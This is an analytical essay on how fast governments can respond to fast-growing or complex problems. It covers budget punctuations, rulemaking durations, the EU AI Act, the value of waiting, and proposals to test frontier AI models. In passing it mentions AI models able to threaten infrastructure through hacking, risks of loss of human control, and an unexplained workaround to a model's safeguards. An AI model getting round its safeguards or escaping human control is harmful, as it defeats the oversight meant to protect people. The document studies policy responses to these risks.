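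*How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?* (Epp and Baumgartner, 2014) tested a version of this objection on US budgets from 1947 to 2012. The full data had an L-kurtosis of 0.621. Removing the nine programmes with the most short-lived jumps, such as disaster relief and farm support, lowered it only to 0.560. Removing programmes whose spending follows fixed formulas raised it slightly, to 0.632. So a few unusual programmes do not create the whole pattern, though some of the remaining programmes still vary more than others.

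The large changes in the same study need careful interpretation. Epp and Baumgartner ranked all yearly changes from the deepest cut to the biggest increase and classed the top and bottom tenths as punctuations. Between 17% and 54% of these were at least partly temporary, depending on how much of the change had to be reversed, and how soon, to count. For example, spending on disaster relief jumps after a hurricane and falls once the rebuilding is finished, even without years of neglect beforehand. They also cite work by Peter John and Shaun Bevan on the United Kingdom, where about half of the sudden changes were procedural or attracted almost no public attention.

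Imitation can also produce bursts of attention. After a bad traffic accident, one member of parliament may ask about road safety, and others may follow because they assume she has noticed something important. Attention then surges even if the government's road policy was adequate. Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, looked for both mechanisms in 10,555 parliamentary questions and 180,265 news items from Belgium in the 1990s.

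They first calculated the L-kurtosis of changes in attention to each issue. They then used statistical models to remove the part of those changes that friction or imitation could predict, and recalculated the L-kurtosis of the remainder. They represented friction with each party's or news outlet's own earlier changes and the time since its last surge, and imitation with its rivals' earlier changes.

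| L-kurtosis of attention | Parliament | News media |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.757 | 0.606 |
| After removing imitation | 0.636 | 0.559 |
| After removing friction | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| After removing both | 0.446 | 0.443 |

Friction accounts for more of the pattern than imitation does in both places, and imitation adds little once friction is removed. But Walgrave and Vliegenthart measured friction with a clock that restarted whenever attention surged, so the measure partly depends on the bursts it is supposed to explain. Their measure of imitation can also mistake two parties reacting to the same event a week apart for one copying the other. Even with both removed, attention was still far from normally distributed, so friction and imitation, as measured, don't explain the whole pattern.

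None of these measures shows whether a decision was good or came in time. If a government doubles its spending on flood defences, the change counts the same whether it comes a year before a flood or ten years after one. A small change may be a sensible response to a small problem, and a blocked bad proposal appears in the data only as stability. Jones and colleagues saw some merit in friction because it means major changes need broad support, and because a government that reacted to every signal could hardly plan ahead.

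### A problem that grows smoothly and fast

Baumgartner and colleagues describe how friction leads a government to do nothing at first about a problem that steadily gets worse, and perhaps not even to measure it. Once the problem passes some threshold, the government may rush to make up for lost time. The threshold rises when a war or another crisis already occupies the government.

A government that waits for the threshold must then also wait for its response to work. Suppose cases of a disease double every three days and a response takes nine days to work. A government that starts at 1,000 cases will face 8,000 when its measures take effect. If other business delays it by six days, it will start at 4,000 cases and face 32,000, four times as many.

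Friction does less damage when problems come and go. Jones and Baumgartner simulated a government that ignores weak signals while pressure from them builds up. Each new signal was random and equally likely to point up or down, so the pressure could disappear before the government acted. Waiting often works well in such conditions, because many problems go away on their own. A problem that keeps doubling produces signals in only one direction, so waiting lets it grow until the pressure is high enough to make the government act.

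The sudden response may then look like an overreaction even when it is still too small. A health minister who triples the number of hospital beds has made an enormous change by the standards of an annual budget, but if the number of patients has grown eightfold, there are fewer beds per patient than before.

The evidence for this account of fast problems is indirect because the data on laws and budgets are mostly annual, and a quantity that doubles every three days could double about 120 times in a year if nothing stopped it. Governments can also use emergency powers to avoid some of the work of reaching agreement, and the relatively low kurtosis of American executive orders is consistent with that. But somebody still has to notice the problem and decide that it is an emergency. The UK's slow start in February 2020 shows that this can take weeks even when officials already know how bad the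 worst case could be.

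## How long laws and regulations take, and when waiting is right

After a government notices a problem and agrees to act, it still has to write the rules. Officials draft a text and consult the people it affects, legislators vote, and companies get time to adapt. Each step adds to the delay between noticing the problem and the rules taking effect.

The law professor Gary Marchant describes the pacing problem, in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. Larry Downes claimed more broadly in his book *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer quotes him in a 2018 post for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most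 technology regulation, and adds that Downes mostly welcomed this gap.

Downes's contrast is too simple, because many technologies improve slowly, and policy often stays the same for years and then changes suddenly. Marchant's version is easier to test, because it depends only on whether protection arrives in time.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. For example, when few people owned cars, hardly anyone could foresee how cars would reshape cities. Once millions of people lived in suburbs and drove to work, a city could not restrict driving without stranding them.

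A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because acting sooner means acting with less knowledge. Thierer objects that scholars who want early control rarely explain what the rules should be. He thinks they are in effect asking for the precautionary principle, under which inventors must show that a product is harmless before selling it.

### Measured durations

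In the United States, Congress passes statutes and leaves much of the detail to federal agencies. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 16 rules. They took about four years on average, and the slowest took nearly 14. In 2012 the GAO found that 58 workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average.

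The European Union (EU) makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on it. According to the Parliament's figures for 2014 to 2019, about nine in ten of these laws passed at first reading, which took about 18 months on average. That average excludes the time the Commission spent preparing the proposal and the time, often two years, that national parliaments get to put an EU directive into their own law.

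Treaties vary even more. Governments began negotiating the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in December 1973, and it entered into force in November 1994. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, entered into force about two years after formal talks began in December 1986, but chemists had published the first warning in 1974.

| Process | Period measured | Time taken |
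|---|---|---|
| 16 US federal rules | Start of work to final rule | About 4 years on average |
| 58 US workplace safety standards | Start of work to final rule | More than 7 years on average |
| EU laws passed at first reading | Proposal to adoption | About 18 months on average |
| Law of the Sea convention | Start of talks to entry into force | Almost 21 years |
| Montreal Protocol | Start of formal talks to entry into force | About 2 years |

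The Montreal Protocol also let its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covered, without having to ratify a new treaty. Governments used this power several times as the evidence grew, so later rounds of regulation were quicker than the first.

### Has American rulemaking slowed?

Many American legal scholars believe that rulemaking has "ossified". Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that strict court review, White House scrutiny and required studies had made agencies slow to write rules and reluctant to start new ones. An agency that expects a lawsuit spends years preparing for it, or issues informal guidance instead of a rule.

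Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee tested this claim in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using thousands of federal regulatory actions from 1983 to 2006. They found that agencies issued many rules, and fairly quickly. If anything, extra procedural requirements seemed to speed rules up, though this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had already waited a long time. In a second study, of Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990, they again found little sign of serious ossification.

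These results do not contradict the GAO's long durations. The GAO chose important rules and counted from the start of the work, while the Yackees included many routine rules and counted from the published proposal. Their method therefore misses delay before the proposal and rules that an agency never attempted. The GAO's averages show that some rules take a long time, but not that rulemaking has become slower, so the claim of a general slowdown is weak. But the slow and contested rules matter most for critical decisions, and there is good evidence that these often take many years.

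### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act shows how a technology can change while legislators are still writing the law. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use. A system that sorted job applications, for instance, would count as high-risk and be subject to rules on data, record-keeping and human oversight. This approach fits poorly with general-purpose models because they can write, translate and program, and so have no single intended use.

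The Council had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It adopted its position a week later and left most of the detail on such systems for the Commission to settle later. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed specific duties for the developers of these models. The final Act has a separate chapter on the models, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

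| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | 0 |
| December 2022 | Council's position | 20 |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | 26 |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | 32 |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | New date for those duties | 79 |
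| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 87 |

The last two dates come from an amending law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The Commission had proposed the postponement the previous November, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Companies had also lobbied for a delay. Leaving technical detail to the standards had kept the Act flexible, but it also added a stage at which the loop could stall.

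A quantity that doubled every year would grow nearly 100-fold between the proposal and December 2027. But the slow drafting had one clear benefit. If the Act had taken the average 18 months, the Parliament and Council would have finished it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and would probably have had to reopen it soon after.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting can be a good policy even when legislators could act at once. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the financial idea of a real option to AI regulation. A company with a real option may make an investment but does not have to, so it can wait for more information and invest only if the prospects look good. Rinehart argues that a regulator has a similar option. A regulator that makes a rule too early loses that flexibility and may address the wrong problem.

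Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new kind of battery is dangerous. If it is, it will cause £10 million of damage in its first year, and the damage will double each year as sales grow. A safety rule would prevent all later damage but cost manufacturers £60 million. One year of use will show whether the battery is dangerous.

Regulating now costs £60 million whether or not the rule is needed. If the government waits a year, it needs the rule only in the dangerous case, when the damage and the rule together cost £70 million. That case has a 40% chance of occurring, so the expected cost of waiting is £28 million.

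This calculation assumes that the rule takes effect as soon as the evidence arrives. If the law takes two more years, the damage reaches £70 million before the rule stops it, and the expected cost rises to £52 million. If the law takes three more years, the damage reaches £84 million, and regulating at the start would have been cheaper.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Regulate now | £60 million |
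| Wait a year, then regulate at once if needed | £28 million |
| Wait a year, then take 2 years to regulate if needed | £52 million |
| Wait a year, then take 3 years to regulate if needed | £84 million |
| Wait a year, with £300 million of permanent damage in that year if the battery is dangerous | £144 million |

In general, let p be the chance of danger, H the harm done before a later rule takes effect, and C the cost of the rule. Waiting is cheaper when

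pH < (1 − p)C

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding an unnecessary rule. In the example, waiting is cheaper if H is below £90 million.

The last row of the table shows how permanent harm can reverse the result. If the dangerous battery permanently poisons a town's water in its first year, at a cost of £300 million, the government learns of the danger too late to prevent the harm. Permanent harm does not always justify acting now, since a small permanent loss may cost less than an unnecessary rule. A rule can also do permanent damage, for example by forcing a company to close for good.

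A temporary rule may be better than either choice. Suppose the government could restrict the battery for a year while engineers test it, at a cost of £10 million, and then impose the rest of the rule for £50 million only if the tests find a danger. The expected cost is £30 million, almost as low as waiting, and nobody suffers the first year's damage. This works only if the government lifts the restriction when the battery proves safe.

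Rinehart points out that regulators already have tools they can use while they wait. He counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other governance documents related to AI, and regulators can also use consumer protection law and recall products. But many of these tools work only after harm has begun. He also argues that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them, but detection is useful only if enough time remains to respond. An article in Lawfare notes that a few weeks' warning might be enough for defenders against AI-assisted hacking, whereas vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer. It adds that there may be no remedy after a company has openly published a dangerous model or exported the chips to run one.

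### Amodei's case for acting now

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that waiting to regulate AI was right until recently but is now wrong. He accepts that governments often have good reasons to move slowly. But he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law.

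Amodei writes that the form of the risks was still unclear in 2023 and 2024, so a detailed law would probably have missed the worst of them. Drawing on Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules, he says that under a fixed list of requirements, unimportant items are likely to take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own list much more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents, so that legislators would have better evidence later.

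Amodei believes this evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was good enough at hacking to threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He proposes mandatory independent tests for the most powerful models, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

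His timing also fits the theory that governments act in bursts, since he describes a "window of opportunity" in which public concern has made politicians unusually willing to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Amodei has a large commercial interest in the outcome. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June and released a new model in the same week as the essay. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accused him of seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

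Amodei answered this charge two months later, saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's proposal partly supports him. The proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, which would exempt most start-ups. But it would cover a large company that gives its models away, and free models compete with Anthropic's paid ones. The argument about delay may still be right, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake.

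Some critics thought the essay asked for too little. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #173*, called it "soft-pedaling". By contrast, the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued in August that an approval agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that food safety rules have not stopped San Francisco from having more than 3,000 restaurants. He did not address the queues. Amodei warns in his own essay that AI could produce so many new drugs that it will "jam or overload" a drug approval system in which a candidate typically takes seven to eight years. An agency that tests AI models could face the same problem if companies produce models faster and faster.

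Shortly before the essay, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) raised the more serious objection that a regulator cannot anticipate every task a model will perform or every tool it will use, including tools not yet invented. The AEI, a free-market think tank, similarly argued that a drug's chemical properties are fixed, but a language model meets an almost endless variety of inputs, and even its developers cannot predict all its failures. If so, the evidence Amodei cites may show that AI is dangerous without showing how to test whether a particular model is safe.

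Helen Toner of Georgetown University added, in remarks published by Encode, that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and would give the company sole access to the model for longer.

These objections are stronger against an official certificate that a model is safe than against a requirement to test for known dangers, since a test that misses some hazards can still find others. The power to reverse a release helps when a danger appears later, but only for models that run on the company's own computers, because nobody can reliably recall a model once people have downloaded it. The case for testing before release is therefore strongest for models that a company intends to publish openly.

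### Acting quickly within the law

Legislatures can pass laws quickly in an emergency. On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets. The House of Representatives voted down a longer version on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. Congress then passed a revised bill, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 October, 13 days after the Treasury's request.

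Legislators gave up much of their usual scrutiny and left the Treasury wide discretion. Within two weeks of the signing, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, though it had presented the plan mainly as a way to buy mortgage assets. Congress kept some control by removing a clause that would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions, creating new oversight bodies and releasing the money in stages. The 13 days leave out the earlier part of the loop, since American house prices had been falling for about two years.

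Emergency vaccine authorisation in 2020 was quick because Congress did not have to pass a law, having already created the power to authorise medical products in an emergency in 2004. Pfizer and BioNTech applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 20 November 2020, and the FDA authorised their COVID-19 vaccine three weeks later, on 11 December.

The FDA accepted less certainty in exchange for this speed. Emergency authorisation requires evidence that a product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, a lower standard than full approval. The FDA asked for about two months of follow-up on at least half the participants, compared with six months or more for the full approval it granted in August 2021. Doctors identified a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had received this type of vaccine. A longer trial of the same size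 might have missed it too, because about 44,000 people are too few to reveal very rare side effects reliably.

In June 2026, the US government acted just as quickly on AI, but with much less procedure. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Center for American Progress. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, explains that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable, the commercial version of Mythos. The controls barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

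In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) opposes mandatory approval of AI models but considers this episode worse. The FDA must at least give technical reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Here, officials relied on verbal evidence and published no standard for what would make a model safe, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Ball also wants Congress to pass a law that limits both companies and officials. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

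The vaccine case is the best model of the three. Congress had decided in calmer times who could act, on what evidence and within what limits, so the FDA could move quickly without inventing a procedure. The weakness of this approach is that legislators must foresee the general kind of emergency years in advance.

### Soft law

Governments and companies can also agree on soft law, which means guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and similar measures that courts cannot directly enforce. Marchant recommends it for AI because people can write it quickly, revise it easily and apply it across borders. He recalls people insisting some 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021 the United States still had no law specifically about nanotechnology.

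Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI from around the world and assessed each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they would deliver what they promised. Those programmes may still have worked, since a company may keep a promise that nobody checks, but outsiders would have little way of knowing.

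Soft law works better when breaking it has consequences. Leading scientific journals, for instance, require stem cell researchers to show that they followed agreed standards before they can publish. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that breaks a code, and courts may treat an established code as the standard of reasonable care. Marchant concedes that AI is a harder case, because companies would have to give up profitable practices, such as manipulating their users, to follow some guidelines.

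The same problem arose in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed that an outside group monitor Anthropic, comparing this to bank supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) objected that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An outside monitor may notice a danger sooner than a government would, but an earlier warning does not speed up the whole loop unless someone can make the company respond.

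## Why complex systems are hard for any central decision-maker

A decision-maker with plenty of time can still fail because a problem is too complex. Soviet planners made five-year economic plans, yet shops often ran out of ordinary goods. To avoid this, the planners would have needed to know what every household wanted, what every factory could make, and how a shortage in one industry would affect the others. More time does not help much if nobody can collect all that information or make sense of it as a whole.

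A problem can be fast but simple, like balancing a broomstick. Reacting sooner helps with that, but it would have helped the planners much less.

### How many responses a regulator needs

In 1956, the British psychiatrist and early cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published a theorem called the law of requisite variety. A regulator is anything that keeps some result steady, such as a thermostat, a doctor or a ministry. Under Ashby's law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter.

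Suppose a machine can develop any of 16 faults, and its operator has four buttons. Ashby assumed that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. Each button can therefore restore normal operation for at most one fault, so four buttons can fully correct at most four. The other 12 faults leave the machine in some other state, however skilled the operator is.

Entropy expresses this more generally. It measures uncertainty in bits, and for possibilities with probabilities pᵢ it is

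H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Sixteen equally likely faults have an entropy of 4 bits, and a choice among four buttons has at most 2 bits. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

In the example, at least 4 − 2 = 2 bits of uncertainty remain, as much as in a draw from four equally likely outcomes.

The proof starts from Ashby's assumption that anyone who knows the response can work out the disturbance from the outcome. So once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Knowing the response removes at most H(R) bits of uncertainty about the disturbance, leaving at least H(D) − H(R) bits. The outcome is at least as uncertain when the response is unknown, so its uncertainty is also at least H(D) − H(R) bits.

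| Available responses | Most variety in responses | Least uncertainty in outcomes | Most faults fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 4 bits | 1 of 16 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2 of 16 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 of 16 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 8 of 16 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0 bits | 16 of 16 |

Ashby's assumption often fails in a way that helps the regulator. A house with thick walls stays about as warm in a strong wind as in a light one, so its heating need not respond differently to each. The reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, for this kind of buffering. If buffering removed 2 bits in the example, four buttons could in principle correct all 16 faults. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) points out that a solid surface need not respond to each raindrop, only to larger disturbances.

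In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to control a system. He is right that the law follows from its assumptions, so no experiment could refute it. It also provides no way to count the disturbances a real ministry faces. In *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019) concede that they have not precisely calculated the complexity in any of their social examples, but argue that rough estimates are enough when the mismatch is large.

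A regulator with enough responses must still choose the right ones. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that there are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten disturbances with ten responses, so working out a good policy can be much harder than carrying it out.

### What one person at the top can coordinate

The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam applied similar reasoning to organisations. In an idealised hierarchy, departments communicate only through their superiors. If a railway department's plans depend on what the factories produce, somebody above both has to take the connection into account. The person at the top must therefore deal with all the ways the largest parts affect one another.

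Bar-Yam (2002) concludes in *Complexity rising* that when one person controls a hierarchy, its coordinated behaviour can be no more complex than that person. A general with 10,000 soldiers can carry out a plan on a much larger scale than he could alone, but he still has to be able to understand the whole plan. If the enemy or the terrain requires more complex coordination than he can manage, the army will fail.

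The limit applies only to behaviour that someone must coordinate, so central control suits some large tasks. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam contrast delivering vaccines with managing individual patients' care. Vaccination means doing almost the same thing for everyone, so a national organisation can plan it centrally. Patients' care needs vary too much for that, so local staff must be free to make different decisions.

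*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) extends Ashby's law to cover this difference. A system must have enough variety at each scale where its environment requires different responses. It must also trade variety at one scale against variety at another. A factory can put all its workers on one assembly line to make thousands of identical cars, or let them work separately to make many different things in small numbers. It cannot do both at once with the same workers and equipment.

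As historical evidence, Bar-Yam points to the end of communist economies, the fall of dictatorships in Central and South America, and companies that replaced middle managers with teams. His most detailed example is a city's food supply, which involves up to thousands of supermarkets and tens of thousands of restaurants, all with different needs. A central planner could manage this only by offering a few products in a few shops, which Bar-Yam notes communist countries were known for doing.

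These cases had many other causes, including war, debt and nationalism. Bar-Yam also did not measure the complexity of any task or any leader, so it is easy to decide after an organisation fails that its task was too complex. As he acknowledges, real organisations are not pure hierarchies, because their departments talk to each other. A leader can also share the work with a committee of specialists, and many large companies with strong central management thrive. The logical part of the argument is more convincing than the history, because giving a leader more authority does not help them understand more connections.

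### Accidents that operators cannot follow

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled by itself. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to, which made things worse. More than half the core melted, and only a newcomer's insight, about two hours into the accident, saved the rest.

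Perrow blamed the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that these effects spread quickly, leaving little time to intervene.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because engineers can understand a crack even if they cannot stop it spreading. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that small failures in such a system will eventually combine and spread before anyone understands them, however hard people try to prevent it. He called these rare accidents "normal" because they are an inherent risk of the system. Where such an accident could be catastrophic, he thought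 people should redesign the system, scale it back or abandon it.

The theory also raises a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling favours central control, because the response must be quick and only managers at the top can see the whole system. But interactive complexity favours control by people close to the equipment, who are the most likely to understand a strange combination of small faults. Perrow found no clear way to meet both needs without massive redesign and a loss of efficiency.

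Most of his evidence came from case studies. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) tested part of the theory on 70 American oil refineries between 1993 and 1997. It found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between refineries' reliability and the resources available to them, which Wolf associated with coupling. This supports the idea that slack matters, but it does not show that accidents are inevitable. *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accident Theory in Petrochemical Plants and Refineries* (Wolf, 2009) noted that very few tests of the theory existed.

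In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objected that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. The first point is hard to dispute, because *Accidents, Normal* itself excludes the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on the grounds that people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. The theory is also hard to disprove. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* observes that even a perfect safety record does not rule out a future normal accident.

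In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, such as backup equipment. They agree that extra safety equipment can cause accidents. In 1966, for instance, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Perrow also recommended looser coupling, so the disagreement is mostly about how often engineers can achieve it at an acceptable cost.

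### The rising cost of managing complexity

Governments often respond to complexity by adding officials, rules and specialised agencies. This gives them more possible responses, but they must then pay and coordinate the additional people. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that such investments eventually bring diminishing returns. Societies tend to adopt the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so each further addition achieves less for the same cost. A society that spends most of its resources maintaining what it has built may then have too little left to respond to the next crisis.

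Tainter's best-known case is the Western Roman Empire. Plunder paid for the early conquests, but later emperors had to fund a large army and administration mainly from taxes on farming. They met repeated crises partly by putting less silver in their silver coins, which were almost pure under Augustus but contained less than 5% silver by about AD 270. Tainter also looked for the pattern in modern research. With Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, he reported in 2010 that patents per inventor had fallen by more than 20% since the 1970s, while teams had grown.

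The main difficulty is measuring what complexity achieves. The benefit of a frontier army is partly the invasions it prevents, which are hard to count, and two modern patents may be worth more than three old ones. The Roman case is also disputed. The eastern half had similar institutions but survived almost a thousand years longer. The historian Peter Heather argued in 2005 that much of the Roman countryside was prosperous in the fourth century, and he put more weight on outside attack.

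Diminishing returns also need not lead to collapse. A city's tenth hospital may save fewer lives than its first and still be worth building, and Tainter accepted that new sources of energy can support further complexity. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) cites him as warning that societies risk collapse when complexity outpaces their capacity to manage it. But Tainter's argument is mainly about the resources that complexity requires, so a society could understand its problems and still lack the resources to solve them.

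### Leaving decisions to people on the spot

Perhaps nobody needs to understand the whole system. Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. In his example, a building has thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them, so the temperature soon evens out within each room, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone studying the whole building then needs only one temperature per room.

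Dividing decisions among managers greatly reduces how much any one person must handle. Suppose a company has ten departments, and each can face any of 16 conditions. Together they have 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, possible combinations, which is 40 bits of variety. If the departments are independent, ten managers with 16 responses each can deal with every combination, and each manager has to handle only 4 bits.

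However, the division of responsibility must match the problem. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine two pairs of friends who need to move two 200-pound couches. Each person can lift 100 pounds but can coordinate only with their own friend. If each pair takes a couch, they succeed. If the pairs are split up, nobody can move either couch, although the group is as strong as before. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore recommend making decisions about independent parts separately and about connected parts together.

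The economist Friedrich Hayek explained in 1945 how people can coordinate decisions that affect one another. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and temporary, such as which ship has spare room this week, and no planner could gather it all in time. Suppose a mine closes and tin becomes scarce. The price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know about the mine. The persistent shortages in planned economies support Hayek's account, although poor incentives and political interference also contributed.

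The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied arrangements that depended on neither a market nor a single central authority. She called systems with many partly independent centres of decision-making polycentric governance. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared American police departments and found that small ones generally served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, though some specialised services, such as crime laboratories, worked better on a larger scale. In later research on more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers tended to get more water to the most distant fields than those run by the government, even though the government had often built more modern equipment.

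Ostrom also documented communities whose local control failed to protect their fisheries and groundwater. Her successful cases usually had clear boundaries, and users could watch one another and punish anyone who took too much. Farmers may also have kept control mainly where irrigation was easier to manage, which would make local control look more effective than it is. Still, her evidence is a good reason to reject the idea that a shared resource always needs a single authority.

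### When a local decision affects everyone

All three replies become much weaker when a local decision has global effects. The parts are then no longer nearly independent, so Simon's simplification fails. Prices may also leave out the harm to people elsewhere, as they did for decades when manufacturers used chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Ostrom's villagers could see a neighbour taking too much water, but no village could observe or punish every factory in the world.

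Links between parts can make a system look safer while creating a risk of total failure. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of 100 ladders, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders are independent, the chance that they all fall is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall but creates a real chance that they all fall at once. Banks that lend to one another create a similar risk, because the loans help each bank survive small losses but can spread a large one.

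Irreversible harm also removes one of the main benefits of decentralisation, which is that people can try different policies and copy the ones that work. A town can abandon a bad traffic scheme after a year. But suppose 100 laboratories each set their own safety rules, and each has a 1% chance per year of releasing a virus that nobody can contain. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one release within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A release from one laboratory would harm everyone, even if most of the others had excellent rules.

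Some central decisions are therefore necessary, but not all of them require a detailed understanding of the system. An international limit on a dangerous chemical can be the same everywhere, so governments can agree on it without knowing how each factory works, and factory managers can then find their own substitutes. The hardest cases need rapid central action and detailed local judgement at the same time, which is Perrow's dilemma on a global scale.

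### A central machine has the same kinds of limits

Replacing a central committee with a computer would not remove these limits. Ashby's law applies to any regulator, because it depends only on the number of disturbances and responses and how they combine. A faster processor would not give the operator in the earlier example a fifth button. It also could not make up for missing sensors, since a machine cannot choose the right response to a fault it has no information about.

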